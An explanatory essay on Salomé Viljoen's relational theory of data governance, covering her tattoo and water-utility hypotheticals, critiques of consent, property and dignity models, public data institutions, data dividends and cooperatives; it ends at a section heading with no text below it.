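# Salomé Viljoen's proposal for democratic governance of data

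## Why individual consent cannot govern inferences about groups

Salomé Viljoen, who teaches at the University of Michigan Law School, proposes that public and collective institutions should decide how organisations collect and use data about people. She argues against the two ideas that dominate debate over data governance (the rules and institutions that control how such data is collected, processed and used). One is that people should control data about themselves by giving or refusing consent, and the other is that they should own it and earn money from it. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, she argues that companies gather data from one person mainly to learn about similar people, who have no part in the transaction.

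Consent is the usual rule for data collection in the United States. Under what lawyers call "notice and consent", a company posts its terms, the user clicks to accept them, and the law presumes that the collection is valid. This approach comes from principles in a 1973 government report, which equated fair processing with individual control. Separate statutes for health, credit, education and children's data add further rights, and a 2018 California law lets people find out what data a company holds on them and opt out of having that data sold. Nearly all of these laws leave it to individuals to read the terms and exercise their rights. Critics often object that nobody can do this. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an average user would need 76 days to read the privacy policies they encounter in a year. Viljoen's objection is different, and would hold even if everyone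 read every policy and bargained with the company as an equal.

### Adam, Ben and the tattoo

Viljoen writes about social data, meaning digital data about people or data from which someone can infer their behaviour. She points out in *Social Data's Role in Law and Political Economy* (2025) that a company can collect data about one person from another person.

The main example in the 2021 article is based on a real project. In 2018 privacy activists reported that the FBI had given nineteen companies and academic groups access to thousands of photographs of tattoos on prisoners and arrestees, to develop software that could recognise individuals and spot gang markings. Viljoen imagines a company, TattooView AI, that sells such software to police. In her first version, a man called Adam has his tattoo photographed in prison, and police later use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo.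 A stronger right for Adam would probably help Ben as well, because Adam would refuse to let the FBI keep the picture and nobody could then use it against Ben.

The second version removes that coincidence. TattooView AI buys a social platform where enthusiasts share pictures of their tattoos. Adam is now a former gang member who regrets his past. He uploads his pictures and tags them as gang tattoos, hoping they will help identify other members. The company trains its system on the pictures, and police detain Ben. Nobody has coerced or deceived Adam, and the police are doing what he wanted.

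Viljoen maps the case on two axes. The vertical data relation runs between Adam and the company that collects his data, and is covered by terms of service, consumer law and privacy law. The horizontal data relation runs between Adam and Ben, who may never meet but share a feature, so data from one supports an inference about the other. Strictly, it connects two populations: P-collect, the people whose tattoo pictures the company collects (Adam, A1, A2 and so on), and P-use, the people on whom police use the tool (Ben, B1, B2 and so on). Ben has a population-level interest in how organisations produce and use data about everyone with that tattoo. He has no special interest in Adam's photograph, since A1's would serve the police just as well. Ben cannot protect his population-level interest by giving or refusing his own data.

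In the second version, a consent rule is satisfied because Adam had notice and agreed. The company took nothing from Ben, so he got no notice and had nothing to refuse. He could have kept every picture of himself off the internet and still ended up in custody. An ownership rule gives Adam title to his pictures and Ben title to pictures of his own arm, which the company never used. A payment rule sends money to Adam but none to Ben, who is harmed by the sale. If Adam instead held a right he could not sign away, he might be able to object when police use his picture against him, but that right would not stop them from using it, or another picture like it, against Ben.

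Ben can still contest his detention and perhaps bring a discrimination claim. The gap Viljoen identifies is in data law, which gives him no standing when a company decides what data to collect and what to build with it.

The BBC's *British man's tattoo wrongly linked to Venezuelan gang in US government document* describes a 2025 case close to the hypothetical, that of Pete Belton, a 44-year-old from Derbyshire. In 2016 a tattoo artist posted a picture of Belton's forearm on Instagram, showing a clock face set to the time of his daughter's birth. The picture later appeared in a US Department of Homeland Security document as one of nine images for identifying members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. A separate scorecard gave four points for tattoos denoting membership, and eight points could be grounds for arrest or deportation. Belton is in Adam's position, and any Venezuelan migrant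 with a clock tattoo on his arm is in Ben's. The lawyer for one man in custody told Michigan Public (2025) that the evidence against him was little more than a tattoo, which she described as a tribute to the football club Real Madrid. The department replied that its assessments went well beyond tattoos and that the man's social media showed membership, which the lawyer denied.

The news stories only partly match Viljoen's example. The BBC account does not involve a trained system, though ROC's *Gang Tattoo Identification* (2026) promotes automated matching of this sort for police investigations. The 2025 cases also concern alleged mistakes, which a right to correct false records might partly fix. Viljoen never says that the inference about Ben is false. Her argument has to hold where the tool is accurate, which is a stronger claim than the news stories can support.

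### Why the inference is the product

Viljoen agrees that Ben's loss is an externality, a harm to someone outside the bargain, but thinks the comparison with pollution is misleading. A factory would probably eliminate its smoke if it could, whereas the link between Adam and Ben is much of what a data company sells. Advertising brought Google $134.81 billion of its $160.74 billion revenue in 2019, and targeted advertising works by sorting people into groups and predicting what members of each group will do. In *Valuing Social Data* (2024), the legal scholar Amanda Parsons and Viljoen later called this kind of worth the "prediction value" of social data, as distinct from its "exchange value".

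This is also why one person achieves little by refusing to share data. One person's data is nearly worthless alone, so a company loses almost nothing when that person withholds it. In an interview with Yancey Strickler, *Legal scholar Salome Viljoen on using data to create the positive conditions of freedom*, Viljoen said that companies could draw every inference they now draw about her even if she had never contributed any data. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica collected data directly from 270,000 people who downloaded an app, and obtained the profiles of about 87 million Facebook users through those people's social networks. Similarly, a customer who agrees to a genetic test discloses something about every blood relative. "As a rule, I cannot consent on behalf of another," Viljoen writes in *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, but in the digital economy people in effect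 do so all the time.

### Property and dignity

Most reformers agree that notice and consent has failed. Viljoen sorts their remedies into two kinds, by whether they treat data more like a thing or more like a person.

Propertarian reform is her name for proposals that give individuals property or wage rights in their data. Its supporters start from the observation that technology companies already treat data as an asset of their own, with contracts and trade secrecy doing the work of title deeds, while the people it came from get nothing. The economist Glen Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner call the result "technofeudalism" and want a labour market in which people earn a wage for the data they produce. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, built a system called Solid to give users "true data ownership". Viljoen finds three claims in such plans:

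- **Control.** Clear legal title lets people decide who may use their data.
- **Market efficiency.** Once people hold title they can bargain with collectors, and trade should settle at a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing.
- **Redistribution.** Payment spreads the wealth of the digital economy more widely.

She takes the grievance behind the third claim seriously. People help make something valuable, get no return from it and sometimes face risks because of it, and she allows that property rights might curb the worst exploitation and redistribute some money. But she has practical doubts about payment, and Ben's case separately undermines the other two claims. Adam's control over his pictures gives Ben no control, and a bargain between Adam and TattooView AI is hardly efficient if Ben loses his liberty as a result.

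Dignitarian reform gives individuals inalienable rights over their data as an extension of the self. Its supporters believe personal data should not be sold at any price. They defend informational self-determination, the power to decide what others may know about oneself. Shoshana Zuboff, the best-known critic in this camp, describes companies invading and strip-mining people's inner lives to predict and steer their behaviour. On this view, a company does harm as soon as it renders a person as a pattern of behaviour, whatever it then does with the pattern.

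European law is the main working example. The EU's charter makes data protection a fundamental right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see, correct and erase data about them, move it elsewhere, and object to its use. Viljoen considers this stronger than any propertarian reform. She also acknowledges that the GDPR imposes duties on companies regardless of what their users choose, and that consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing data. But she objects that much still depends on individual choice. For example, Facebook's facial recognition, once banned in Europe, returned there because users could opt in.

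The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. Once someone labels Ben a "suspected gang member", that label relates to him, so a law like the GDPR could let him contest it. Viljoen briefly concedes that the definition allows some readings that are not individualist. But even if the label counts as Ben's personal data, his rights would begin only after the system had labeled him. He would still have no say over the training data or whether anyone should build the tool.

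Another of Viljoen's examples involves an employer rather than the police. Amy is in the first three months of pregnancy and does not want her employer to know. The employer could buy this information from her fertility app. It could also hire a firm that compares Amy with women known to be pregnant and reports a 95 per cent chance that she is too. Both methods harm her dignity equally, but a right over the data she gave the app would cover only the purchase. Viljoen would still keep individual rights against re-identification from aggregate data and over unique biometric identifiers.

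Propertarian and dignitarian reforms cannot simply be combined. Paying people for their data would let companies keep recording them in detail, which dignitarians object to. Forbidding the sale of data would remove the income that propertarians want to share out.

### Inequality as a harm in its own right

Viljoen finds "truth and import" in both accounts of the wrong, as unjust enrichment and as violation of the inner self. She adds a third account, in which data production can be unjust because it enacts or amplifies inequality between groups, even when nobody has wronged the person whose data is recorded.

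The US immigration authorities' purchase of phone location data from a company called Venntel shows how the accounts differ. The data came from ordinary games and weather apps on millions of phones, and the authorities used it to find suspected undocumented immigrants by phone activity in remote border areas. The apps collected data from every phone owner under roughly the same conditions, and many owners may never have meaningfully consented. But an undocumented immigrant in the database ran a serious risk of arrest through it, while a citizen ran almost none. Better consent forms or payments to every phone owner would not have changed that difference. For Viljoen, the practice is wrong because it turns a shared feature, here a pattern of movement, into a means of dominating the people who have it.

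The philosophy behind this is relational egalitarianism, which judges a society by how its members relate to one another as well as by what each has. Viljoen draws on Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that democratic equality means people "stand in relation of equality to others", and on Iris Marion Young, who treats thorough democracy as the opposite of domination. Samuel Scheffler provides a more practical test, which is that in a relation of equals, equally important interests constrain joint decisions to the same extent, whoever holds them.

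A standard like this requires someone to make judgements that consent rules avoid, such as which groupings matter. Viljoen contrasts pregnant women, a category with a long history of subordination, with "redheads who like cats". Most cases are harder. Adam also has a real interest in seeing gang members caught, as does anyone living near a violent gang, and Viljoen calls the tattoo scheme only "potentially" unjust. Her legitimacy problem is how to tell legitimate from illegitimate uses of data without handing the question back to each individual, and she argues for public institutions as the answer.

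In February 2021, the privacy scholar Ari Waldman considered how much of this was new when he reviewed a draft of the article for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal academics recommend one another's work. He describes Viljoen's point that privacy law focuses on individuals as "well worn" ground. Scholars had already turned to privacy's social value and its connection with trust. Priscilla Regan had argued that market forces make it hard for anyone to have privacy unless everyone has a minimum of it, and Helen Nissenbaum had tied privacy to the norms of the setting in which information moves. Waldman credits Viljoen with two advances. First, she identifies the horizontal relation and recognizes that the arrested man has an interest of his own, whoever uploaded the picture. Second, she diagnoses the harm, which he thinks may be her central contribution: using ordinary technology makes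 people unwitting accomplices in the subordination of others.

Viljoen distinguishes her account from those of her predecessors in a similar way. They saw that the loss of privacy has social causes and social costs, she writes, but they still counted it as wrong because it damages people's capacity to form and act on a will of their own. In her doorbell example, Alice installs an Amazon Ring camera and joins its neighbourhood app, knowing and approving of the company's partnership with the local police. The camera also records her neighbours Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black. Both may be safer for it, but Cara faces a greater risk that an alert will end in violence against her. Alice's autonomy is intact, and an account based only on damage to self-determination would have trouble explaining why Cara's position is worse than Beatrice's.

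## Viljoen's case for public data institutions

Viljoen explains her standard of legitimacy by comparing two imaginary water suppliers. Watercorp is a company that records every use of water in a town's homes, building a detailed picture of how each household lives. It might use the records to help people save water, but it might also charge more at peak hours, steer customers towards a client's bottled drinks, sell what it learns to insurers and employers, or test ways of making people pay their bills. Waterorg is the public water authority in an area prone to drought. It collects the same records to cut consumption and share water fairly as supplies run down. The driest districts are also the poorest and have a higher share of minority residents.

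Some residents object to Waterorg's plan, among them a woman Viljoen calls Cate. She does not want the authority to watch her household, and she expects the data to lead to limits on her water. A strong dignitarian law would let her refuse Waterorg just as she could refuse Watercorp. A strong propertarian law would let her demand payment from either, and an authority that took the data for free might face a claim that it had seized private property. Under both laws it makes no difference whether the supplier is planning for a drought or selling bottled drinks, or whether residents have any control over it, but Viljoen thinks data law should depend on these differences.

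### Why refusal protects so little

Cate cannot keep Waterorg from learning about her, because it can look at similar households instead. In an invented example, 200 households of the same size in the same neighbourhood use an average of 100 units of water a week, and Cate uses 130. If she shares her data, Waterorg's estimate for a household like hers is 100. If she refuses, the estimate from the other 199 households is 99.85. Any policy based on the estimate will treat her the same way whether or not she shares her data.

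Large numbers of refusals do change the result, and they may harm other people. In another invented example, 600 of the 1,000 households in a poor district refuse. Those 600 use 120 units each, perhaps because their families are larger, and the other 400 use 80. The authority has data only on the 400, so it estimates an average of 80, but the true average is 104 (600 × 120 plus 400 × 80, divided by 1,000). It sends the district 80,000 units instead of 104,000, a shortfall of 23 per cent that may also affect the households that cooperated.

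The error arises only because the two groups differ. If the refusers also used 80 units, the estimate would be right even with 600 households missing. A meter on the district's main pipe would also give the total without recording each household's use. So the example supports compulsory collection only where the authority needs household detail and the people who refuse differ from those who don't. Viljoen's real-world case, contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic, is less clear-cut. Public-health authorities wanted 60 per cent of people to use the apps, but she notes a report that they were still effective at much lower rates.

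### When collection can be compulsory

Viljoen concludes that Waterorg may collect data from everyone, including Cate, on certain conditions. The main one is what she calls "full institutional recognition", which means that the people affected must have standing to shape the purposes and terms of collection, including both the residents who object and those in the dry districts who would suffer most without the data. The collection must also serve public ends. Waterorg, unlike Watercorp, works under constitutional limits on how it may use data against individuals. Watercorp's customers might have a right to leave or to demand money, but they have no say in why the company collects data.

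Governments already compel people to provide a lot of data. The US Internal Revenue Service could not collect taxes without it, and financial regulators depend on compulsory disclosure. Viljoen expects that providing healthcare, housing or clean water fairly will also require some compulsory collection. She objects to individual rights of refusal partly because they could block it.

The water example is easy partly because Waterorg has both a better purpose than Watercorp and a better claim to represent residents. A harder comparison would be between a company that manages droughts well under a strict public contract and an elected authority that sells household records to insurers to balance its budget. The company might meet Viljoen's conditions if residents had a real part in setting the contract. The authority would probably not meet them, which would mean that public ownership alone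 doesn't make data collection legitimate.

The constitutional limits may also be weaker than the example suggests. In an earlier essay, *Data as Property?* (Phenomenal World, 2020), Viljoen pointed out that US immigration authorities might have needed a warrant to get phone locations from carriers or app companies, but they avoided a possible constitutional challenge by buying the data from Venntel.

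### What Amy could still refuse

The case of Amy, the pregnant employee, shows the scope of the individual rights that Viljoen would keep. If Amy's records went into a public study of maternal health, the right against re-identification would make it unlawful to trace them back to her. But neither that right nor the one over biometric identifiers would stop a firm from predicting that she is pregnant, because the firm starts with her name and doesn't need to re-identify anyone.

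To stop the prediction, a public body would have to make a rule for early-pregnancy data as a category and weigh Amy's interest alongside others. A ban on collecting such data would protect her, but women who want to track their pregnancies in an app would lose a useful service. Viljoen counts their wish to share data as a dignitarian interest too. But she also argues that the data is sensitive because it exposes women to pressure over contested choices, including abortion. One possible compromise would let apps use the data to serve their users but forbid employers to buy or infer it. Viljoen does not draft such a rule, but her analysis points towards one because the rule would cover the prediction as well as the purchase.

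### Institutions that might apply the standard

Viljoen's boldest suggestion is a public data trust, a public or independent body that manages data as a common resource for public purposes. In 2018 Andrea Nahles, then leader of Germany's Social Democrats, proposed a national data trust that would work rather like a drug patent. A technology company would keep exclusive use of its data for a set number of years, after which the data would pass into the public domain and a trust or independent agency would manage it for the public good. The delay is a weakness if the aim is to prevent harm, because TattooView AI could sell its tool to the police for the whole term before the public had any say over the pictures.

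A milder law would leave the data with the company but require it to give national statistical offices access, under safeguards set by legislators or an agency. That would add public uses of the data without ending any private ones, and the company would still decide what to collect.

Viljoen would also expand the role of institutions that already manage information. The US Census Bureau, other statistical agencies, the Library of Congress and local libraries have long professional experience, strict limits on what they can use data for, and high standards of confidentiality. The National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and the Food and Drug Administration already manage scientific data, and the Human Genome Project could be a model for a new public authority. "None are perfect," she writes. People trust a census bureau partly because its job is narrow, and she does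 not explain how it would keep that trust with a much broader job.

She hopes such bodies would change which data gets collected. Companies know a great deal about what people buy, but have produced comparatively little data on waste, water use or how financial wealth moves around the world. Employers screen and monitor workers, but workers can find out little about an employer's record on harassment or discrimination.

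### Barcelona and Toronto

Barcelona is one of the few places Viljoen names that had tried something like this. *Empowering Digital Democracy* (2024), a political science article, reviews two of the city's experiments. In one, part of the EU-funded DECODE project (2017 to 2019), residents put sensors in their homes and neighbourhoods to measure noise and air quality, and could add the readings to a shared pool, or data commons. The city also wrote "data sovereignty" clauses into its contracts that required suppliers to hand over the data they gathered, in a machine-readable format.

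The results were modest. According to the article, a hundred residents installed 24 sensors, which produced 1.7 million readings in three months. Vodafone was the only large company to accept the data clause, and agreeing the terms took almost a year. The city had too few staff trained in data science and struggled to connect the new data to its existing systems. After the 2019 local elections, the Socialist Party joined the governing coalition and took over digital policy, and it had other priorities. The project, which had relied heavily on the mayor's support and on Francesca Bria, the official who led it, faltered. Viljoen cited Barcelona as a promising example in 2020 and 2021, after this change in control. The article nevertheless describes the pilot as a prototype that proved an alternative was possible and inspired a follow-up in Hamburg.

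The sensor pilot is poor evidence for or against compulsory collection, because each participant chose what to share and how anonymous to be. The contract clauses are closer to Viljoen's proposal, since an elected city government set terms for data about everyone who used a service. But an election weakened the policy, and on her account elections are a large part of what makes a body like Waterorg legitimate. An independent trust might better survive a change of government, but voters would have less control over it.

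Sidewalk Labs, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, wanted to build a "smart" neighbourhood on Toronto's waterfront. When residents campaigned against it, the company proposed a civic data trust to manage the data collected there. Viljoen objects that the proposal bundled the licence to collect data with the licence to use it, and increased proprietary control over the more sensitive and valuable personal information. On her theory, bundling is a serious fault because the people whom sensors record on a street and the people affected by a product built from the recordings may be different groups. Permission to install the sensors therefore should not determine what anyone may build from the data.

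### The European Health Data Space

The European Union is creating something closer to Waterorg. Under its European Health Data Space, researchers, companies and public bodies will be able to reuse patients' records for purposes such as research and policy-making. They will need a permit from a new kind of agency, a health data access body, but as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains, they will not need each patient's consent for each study. According to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, users may not exploit the data for marketing or for decisions that could harm individuals. They must work in a secure system from which they cannot download personal data, and they may not try to re-identify anyone. Patients can opt out and later opt back in, but some important public-interest uses may still include the data of those who have opted out.

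This is close to Viljoen's position. Patients are included by default, public rules fix the permitted purposes, and patients keep their right against re-identification. The opt-out could recreate the problem of the poor district if the patients who leave differ from those who stay, and the public-interest exception lets authorities bypass the opt-out. The European Parliament and the member governments agreed the purposes when they passed the regulation, so patients were represented only indirectly.

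It is too early to know how well the system works. The regulation came into force in March 2025, but the rules on reuse will not cover most records until March 2029, or genomic data until March 2031. Kennedys' *The European Health Data Space is in force* lists some preparatory provisions that start in March 2027, including templates for permits. In October 2026, *EHDS gaat van Europese regels naar uitvoering in de praktijk*, in the Dutch trade publication ICT&health, reported that about 130 representatives of member states, European projects and the Commission had met shortly before the summer to discuss what the countries still needed. The access bodies still had to build capacity, and it was unclear how they would handle requests that combine data from several countries.

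### Who is the public?

In April 2022 Viljoen presented her article at the Vagts roundtable, a session of the American Society of International Law's annual meeting, and two of the respondents published their replies. In *Remarks by Kirk J. Nahra* (2023), the privacy lawyer Kirk Nahra described how US health privacy rules already allow routine uses of patient data without consent. Regulators worked out which uses a health system normally needs and allowed them automatically. They wrote separate small rules for some national priorities and required specific permission for everything else. This is a working precedent for deciding by public rule what data may be used for. However, it covers only health insurers, care providers and their contractors, so it would probably miss Amy's fertility app. Nahra also warned that a single regime for all data could lose useful nuance. That is a good argument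 against one national data authority, but a weaker one against the various specialised bodies Viljoen lists.

The law professor Asaf Lubin is more worried in *Collective Data Rights and Their Possible Abuse* (2023). He argues that a right held by a group requires a line between members and outsiders, and that such lines are to some extent arbitrary, especially online. A government could draw the line to exclude the minority the right was meant to help. Lubin points to China, which appeals to collective sovereignty while it tracks the Uyghurs. He asks what claim anyone could raise against an authoritarian choice if each nation has the final say over its data.

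Part of the difficulty Lubin raises does not apply to Viljoen's proposal. Her populations consist of whoever an inference connects, so Ben can be counted without identifying with anyone else, and she does not propose rights for groups with a fixed membership. But her proposal faces a similar difficulty in deciding which public should govern. Viljoen lists that question, along with how to show special concern for minorities, and leaves both open.

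In the water example, it is clear whom to represent because the people affected live in the municipality the pipes serve. Most data has no such boundary. A picture of a Derbyshire man's tattoo ended up in a US government document about a Venezuelan gang. The people with most to lose from Venntel's location data were undocumented immigrants, who cannot vote in US national elections. A body that answered only to voters would fail Viljoen's condition in one of her own main examples of domination. She would need a way to represent people without a vote, such as reserved seats or an advocate with power to block a project, and the article does not include one.

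Direct participation is not a simple solution either. *Empowering Digital Democracy* reports that less than 10 per cent of the population had signed up for Madrid's online platform for citizens' proposals, and that awareness of it was highest among people with university degrees. Two of the 25,418 proposals made by the end of 2018 reached a vote.

Even perfect representation would leave some cases unsettled. Suppose a council that includes people with gang tattoos and people who live near violent gangs votes narrowly to let police use TattooView AI. The decision is legitimate if a fair process is enough, but it may still be unjust if democracy also means the absence of domination, as Viljoen believes. She wants both fair process and freedom from domination, and does not say which prevails. Her formula for compulsory collection is circular on this point, since it requires "legitimate forms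 of collective self willing" and "legitimate public ends". Under her standard, the company could no longer defend the tool by relying on Adam's consent, and somebody would have to speak for Ben before the company built it, but the standard does not determine how the council should vote.

Lubin proposes building collective rules around individual rights and keeping those rights as a universal minimum. Viljoen partly agrees, accepting that rights like those in the GDPR may be a useful backstop. Unlike Lubin, she thinks other interests may "at times supersede" individual ones when they conflict.

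In *An Argument For Positive Political Theories of Data Governance* (2022), an essay based on her remarks at a separate Georgetown symposium, Viljoen describes claims about data as claims about a power that law creates, and considers who should decide how to use it. She wants people to be able to demand that data, including data held by companies, be used for certain purposes, and also to demand not to be recorded. The first kind of demand would help residents of the dry districts, who need Waterorg to act on the data it has. But whoever decides how to use the power can abuse it, and Lubin's minimum of individual rights would prevent them from making some decisions.

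## Data dividends, data cooperatives and private data trusts

Waterorg would pay residents nothing for their data, which seems fair if they get a more reliable water supply in return. Commercial platforms are harder to defend on those grounds, because most of the profit goes to shareholders. Three rival reforms respond to this complaint or to distrust of the state. A data dividend would pay people from the wealth that companies make with data. A data cooperative would let members own and run the organisation that manages their data, and a private data trust would have trustees manage the data.

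### The case for paying people

The argument for dividends is that users contribute to a platform's profits. A social network without users would have no audience to sell to advertisers and no behaviour to learn from. Its users get a free service, but they never negotiated that exchange and get no share when profits rise. Stronger privacy rights would not change this. In her Phenomenal World essay, Viljoen concedes that dividends, however meagre, would redistribute money, which dignitarian reforms cannot do.

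The computer scientist Jaron Lanier was one of the first to describe data as labour, in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). Eric Posner and Glen Weyl took up the idea in *Radical Markets* (2018). They prefer the term "labour" to "property" because it recognises that people create the value of data and don't merely own it. Viljoen doubts that the label matters much in law. Partners in a law firm, for example, can contribute work but be paid a share of the profits, with the better legal protection and lower tax of owners.

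Andrew Yang, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, tried to build a movement around data dividends. After his campaign he launched the Data Dividend Project, which invited Americans to sign up and let its team press for their data rights. "Our data is our property," the project declared on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products. It wanted companies like Facebook and Google to pay their users, but Facebook's parent company, Meta, still doesn't pay its users a data dividend. Yang has since turned to taxation. In March 2026 Fortune reported his call to "stop taxing labor" and tax AI instead.

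The largest current proposal, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, also relies on tax. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put that stock in a public fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion, and an initial annual dividend of 5 per cent would give each person about $1,000 (McNeal, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, 2026). Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, and paying $1,000 to each of roughly 340 million people would use nearly all of it. The bill would also fund housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026), so Congress would have to pay people less or draw more from the fund.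 The plan may also fail in court, as a congressional report warned of constitutional challenges (IANS, *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*, 2026).

Supporters base the public's claim partly on data. MoveOn's *Tell Congress*, a petition for the bill, credits the companies' rise to "the labor, data, and infrastructure built by everyday Americans". But people would not have to sell data to get the money, and the payment would not depend on how much data they had supplied. The plan is therefore quite different from Yang's and avoids several of Viljoen's objections to paying for data.

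### How much is there to share?

Meta's accounts give a rough idea of what a single platform could pay. Meta (2026) reported net income of $60.458 billion for 2025, and an average of 3.58 billion people used at least one of its apps each day that December. If Meta divided its entire profit equally among them, each would receive $16.89 for the year, or about $1.41 a month.

That year's profit was unusually low because of a one-time tax charge of $15.93 billion, which Meta (2025) recorded in the third quarter. Adding it back raises the payment to about $21. A more generous estimate, which leaves out Meta's costly virtual-reality business, uses the apps' operating profit before tax of $102.469 billion, or about $29 a person. These figures are world averages, and an American's share would probably be higher if Meta paid people according to what advertisers spend to reach them. But a real dividend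 would be only a fraction of the profit.

Small payments do not refute the argument that people deserve to be paid for the data they contribute. A worker may deserve a wage even if it is low, and a person who uses many services could collect from each. But small payments make a dividend a weak remedy for inequality, at least if it comes from platforms like Meta and depends on each person's own data.

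### Why people would sell too cheaply

Viljoen raises the objection, made by some critics of dividends, that nobody could run a system of tiny payments on this scale, but she warns against relying on it because online advertising exchanges already handle billions of instant transactions. She has more serious doubts about whether people could bargain effectively over their data. Because one person's data is worth so little, a company can ignore any seller who holds out. The buyers are few and know what the data is for, while the sellers are scattered and do not think of themselves as a group. Data collection is also designed to be painless, so it gives people less reason to organise than bad working conditions sometimes give employees.

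She also worries that people who need money would feel the most pressure to sell their data, which would make privacy even more of a privilege than it is now. Sellers would also struggle to judge the risk. Someone who tagged friends in online photos in 2009 could not have known that companies would use the pictures ten years later to build facial recognition for the police.

The objections about low prices and pressure on the poor partly conflict, because an offer of $17 a year would not force many Americans to give up their privacy. The pressure would be real if companies paid much more for particularly revealing data, such as health records, or if they made the same offer in much poorer countries.

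The price of data may be low even when two people both care about privacy, because their data can be correlated. Suppose that Cate's water use has a correlation of 0.8 with that of her neighbour Dan. A company with Dan's exact data can explain 64 per cent of the variance in Cate's (0.8 squared), which leaves at most 36 per cent for Cate to sell or protect.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models this effect formally. The company in the model sees each person's trait with random noise added, so it learns less than in the simple example. If only Cate sells, the company must pay her 0.50 times the value she puts on her privacy. If Dan sells too and the correlation between their traits is 0.8, the formula gives her a price of only 0.275 times that value, because Dan's data has already exposed part of what she was protecting. At a correlation of 0.9, the company would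 pay less for both people's data than for one person's alone.

As a result, a trade can leave people worse off. Suppose a perfect prediction about either neighbour is worth 1 to the company, but each neighbour values the privacy at stake at 2. Neither should sell. But with a correlation of 0.8, the company can buy from both at 0.55 each. Each neighbour loses privacy worth 1.19, a net loss of 0.64 after payment, and the company makes a profit of only 0.09. Cate might as well accept, because if Dan sells, she will lose 0.64 even if she refuses.

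If both refused, neither would lose anything, and neither would gain by accepting that price alone. Both outcomes are possible in the model, but it assumes that the company gets the one it prefers. It also assumes that traits follow a normal distribution, that the company makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, and that the loss of privacy grows in proportion to the accuracy of the prediction. The last assumption leaves out much of what matters to Viljoen, who would judge Watercorp and Waterorg differently even if they predicted a household's water use equally well.

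Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. They suggest an intermediary that would transform each person's data to remove its correlation with other people's. That would protect Cate from Dan's choices, but it would also destroy the information that Waterorg needs to estimate demand from households that don't share.

A higher price for Adam's tattoo pictures would still not help Ben. Paying everyone equally, as the Sanders bill would, could at least give Ben some money. But in Viljoen's words, "distributing the spoils of exploitative data relations does not equalize those data relations." The Sanders plan partly addresses this, because an independent commission would manage the fund and could block company decisions that harm the public. Any real help for Ben would come from that power rather than from the $1,000 payment.

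### Taxing collection instead

Parsons and Viljoen give another reason why a share of profits may miss much of what companies gain from data. They imagine Anna, a pregnant user of a free app called Pineapple, which sells insights about its users to advertisers, employment agencies and credit agencies. When another woman, Becca, changes her habits in similar ways, those clients can infer that she is pregnant too, as in Amy's case, even though she has never used the app.

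Prediction value is the usefulness of such data for inferring what people are like or will do, and for acting on it. Exchange value is what something sells for on a market. A diaper company that sends Becca a coupon may turn prediction value into exchange value directly. An employer may use the same prediction to exclude her from a pool of applicants, which might lower its costs but would never appear as income from data. Companies can also use prediction value to increase their market power or influence regulation. A dividend based on data sales would leave out most of this value, and one based on profits would leave out any power that had not yet produced a profit.

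Existing taxes have a similar problem. In a 2025 review for Jotwell, the tax scholar Adam Thimmesch explains that governments have struggled to tax data that companies do not directly turn into money, as when people exchange data for a free service. He reads the article he reviews as an invitation to consider more fundamental changes, such as taxing data collection itself. A company would owe tax when it gathered data, regardless of what it later earned from it. The government would not need to work out what Anna had contributed, and could spend the money on people like Becca who had contributed nothing.

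The economic model gives this idea limited support. Taxes set separately for each person could produce the best outcome but would be impractical. A uniform tax on all data transactions would improve matters only under some conditions. It would make both harmful and useful collection more expensive, so a legislature would probably want to exempt bodies like Waterorg. The legislature would then have to decide which purposes deserve an exemption, which is the political judgement that Viljoen thinks data law cannot avoid.

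### Cooperatives and worker collectives

Cate and Dan would both benefit from agreeing to refuse together, and a cooperative could help them do so. It could also hire experts, bargain over the price and let members vote on what buyers may do with the data, little of which individual sellers can do.

Michele Loi, Paul-Olivier Dehaye and Ernst Hafen make a broader case for data cooperatives in *Towards Rawlsian 'Property-Owning Democracy' through Personal Data Platform Cooperatives* (2020). They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished a welfare state, which lets wealth concentrate and then redistributes some of the income, from a property-owning democracy, which spreads productive assets widely from the start. A data dividend fits the first model because the company keeps the data and the power that comes with it, while cooperatives fit the second because members control the data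 together. Hafen had already helped to found the Swiss health-data cooperative MIDATA. Its members vote on how to run it, and account holders choose which research projects may use their data. MIDATA does not pay them for the data, so its appeal depends more on control and public benefit than on income.

Trust is another argument for cooperatives. Viljoen cites a 2021 Mozilla survey in which almost all respondents thought people would trust a collective of peers with their data more than the government, or even themselves. But the respondents were organisations building alternative forms of data governance, which had reason to believe this, rather than the people whose data was at stake.

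One of the projects Mozilla studied, Abalobi, serves fishing communities in South Africa. The communities use its data to track where their fish is sold and to find restaurants and other buyers. Fishing cooperatives manage the platform and make decisions about it collectively. The data is useful to the people who supply it, even if nobody buys it.

Viljoen is more favourable towards worker data collectives, in which employees gather data about their own working conditions. Employers already monitor their staff, and the collectives try to build up evidence that workers can use. WeClock, for instance, is an app that lets workers record data for themselves and their unions while protecting their privacy. Such records can help document wage theft or breaches of safety rules, and unions can use them to negotiate over the algorithms that manage people at work.

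These collectives also suit her theory better than most cooperatives do. The workers who supply the data are largely the same people whom the employer's software manages, so a vote among them represents most of those affected. But an agreement over hiring software, for example, would affect applicants like Becca, who have no vote because they do not yet work there.

### Who speaks for the people outside?

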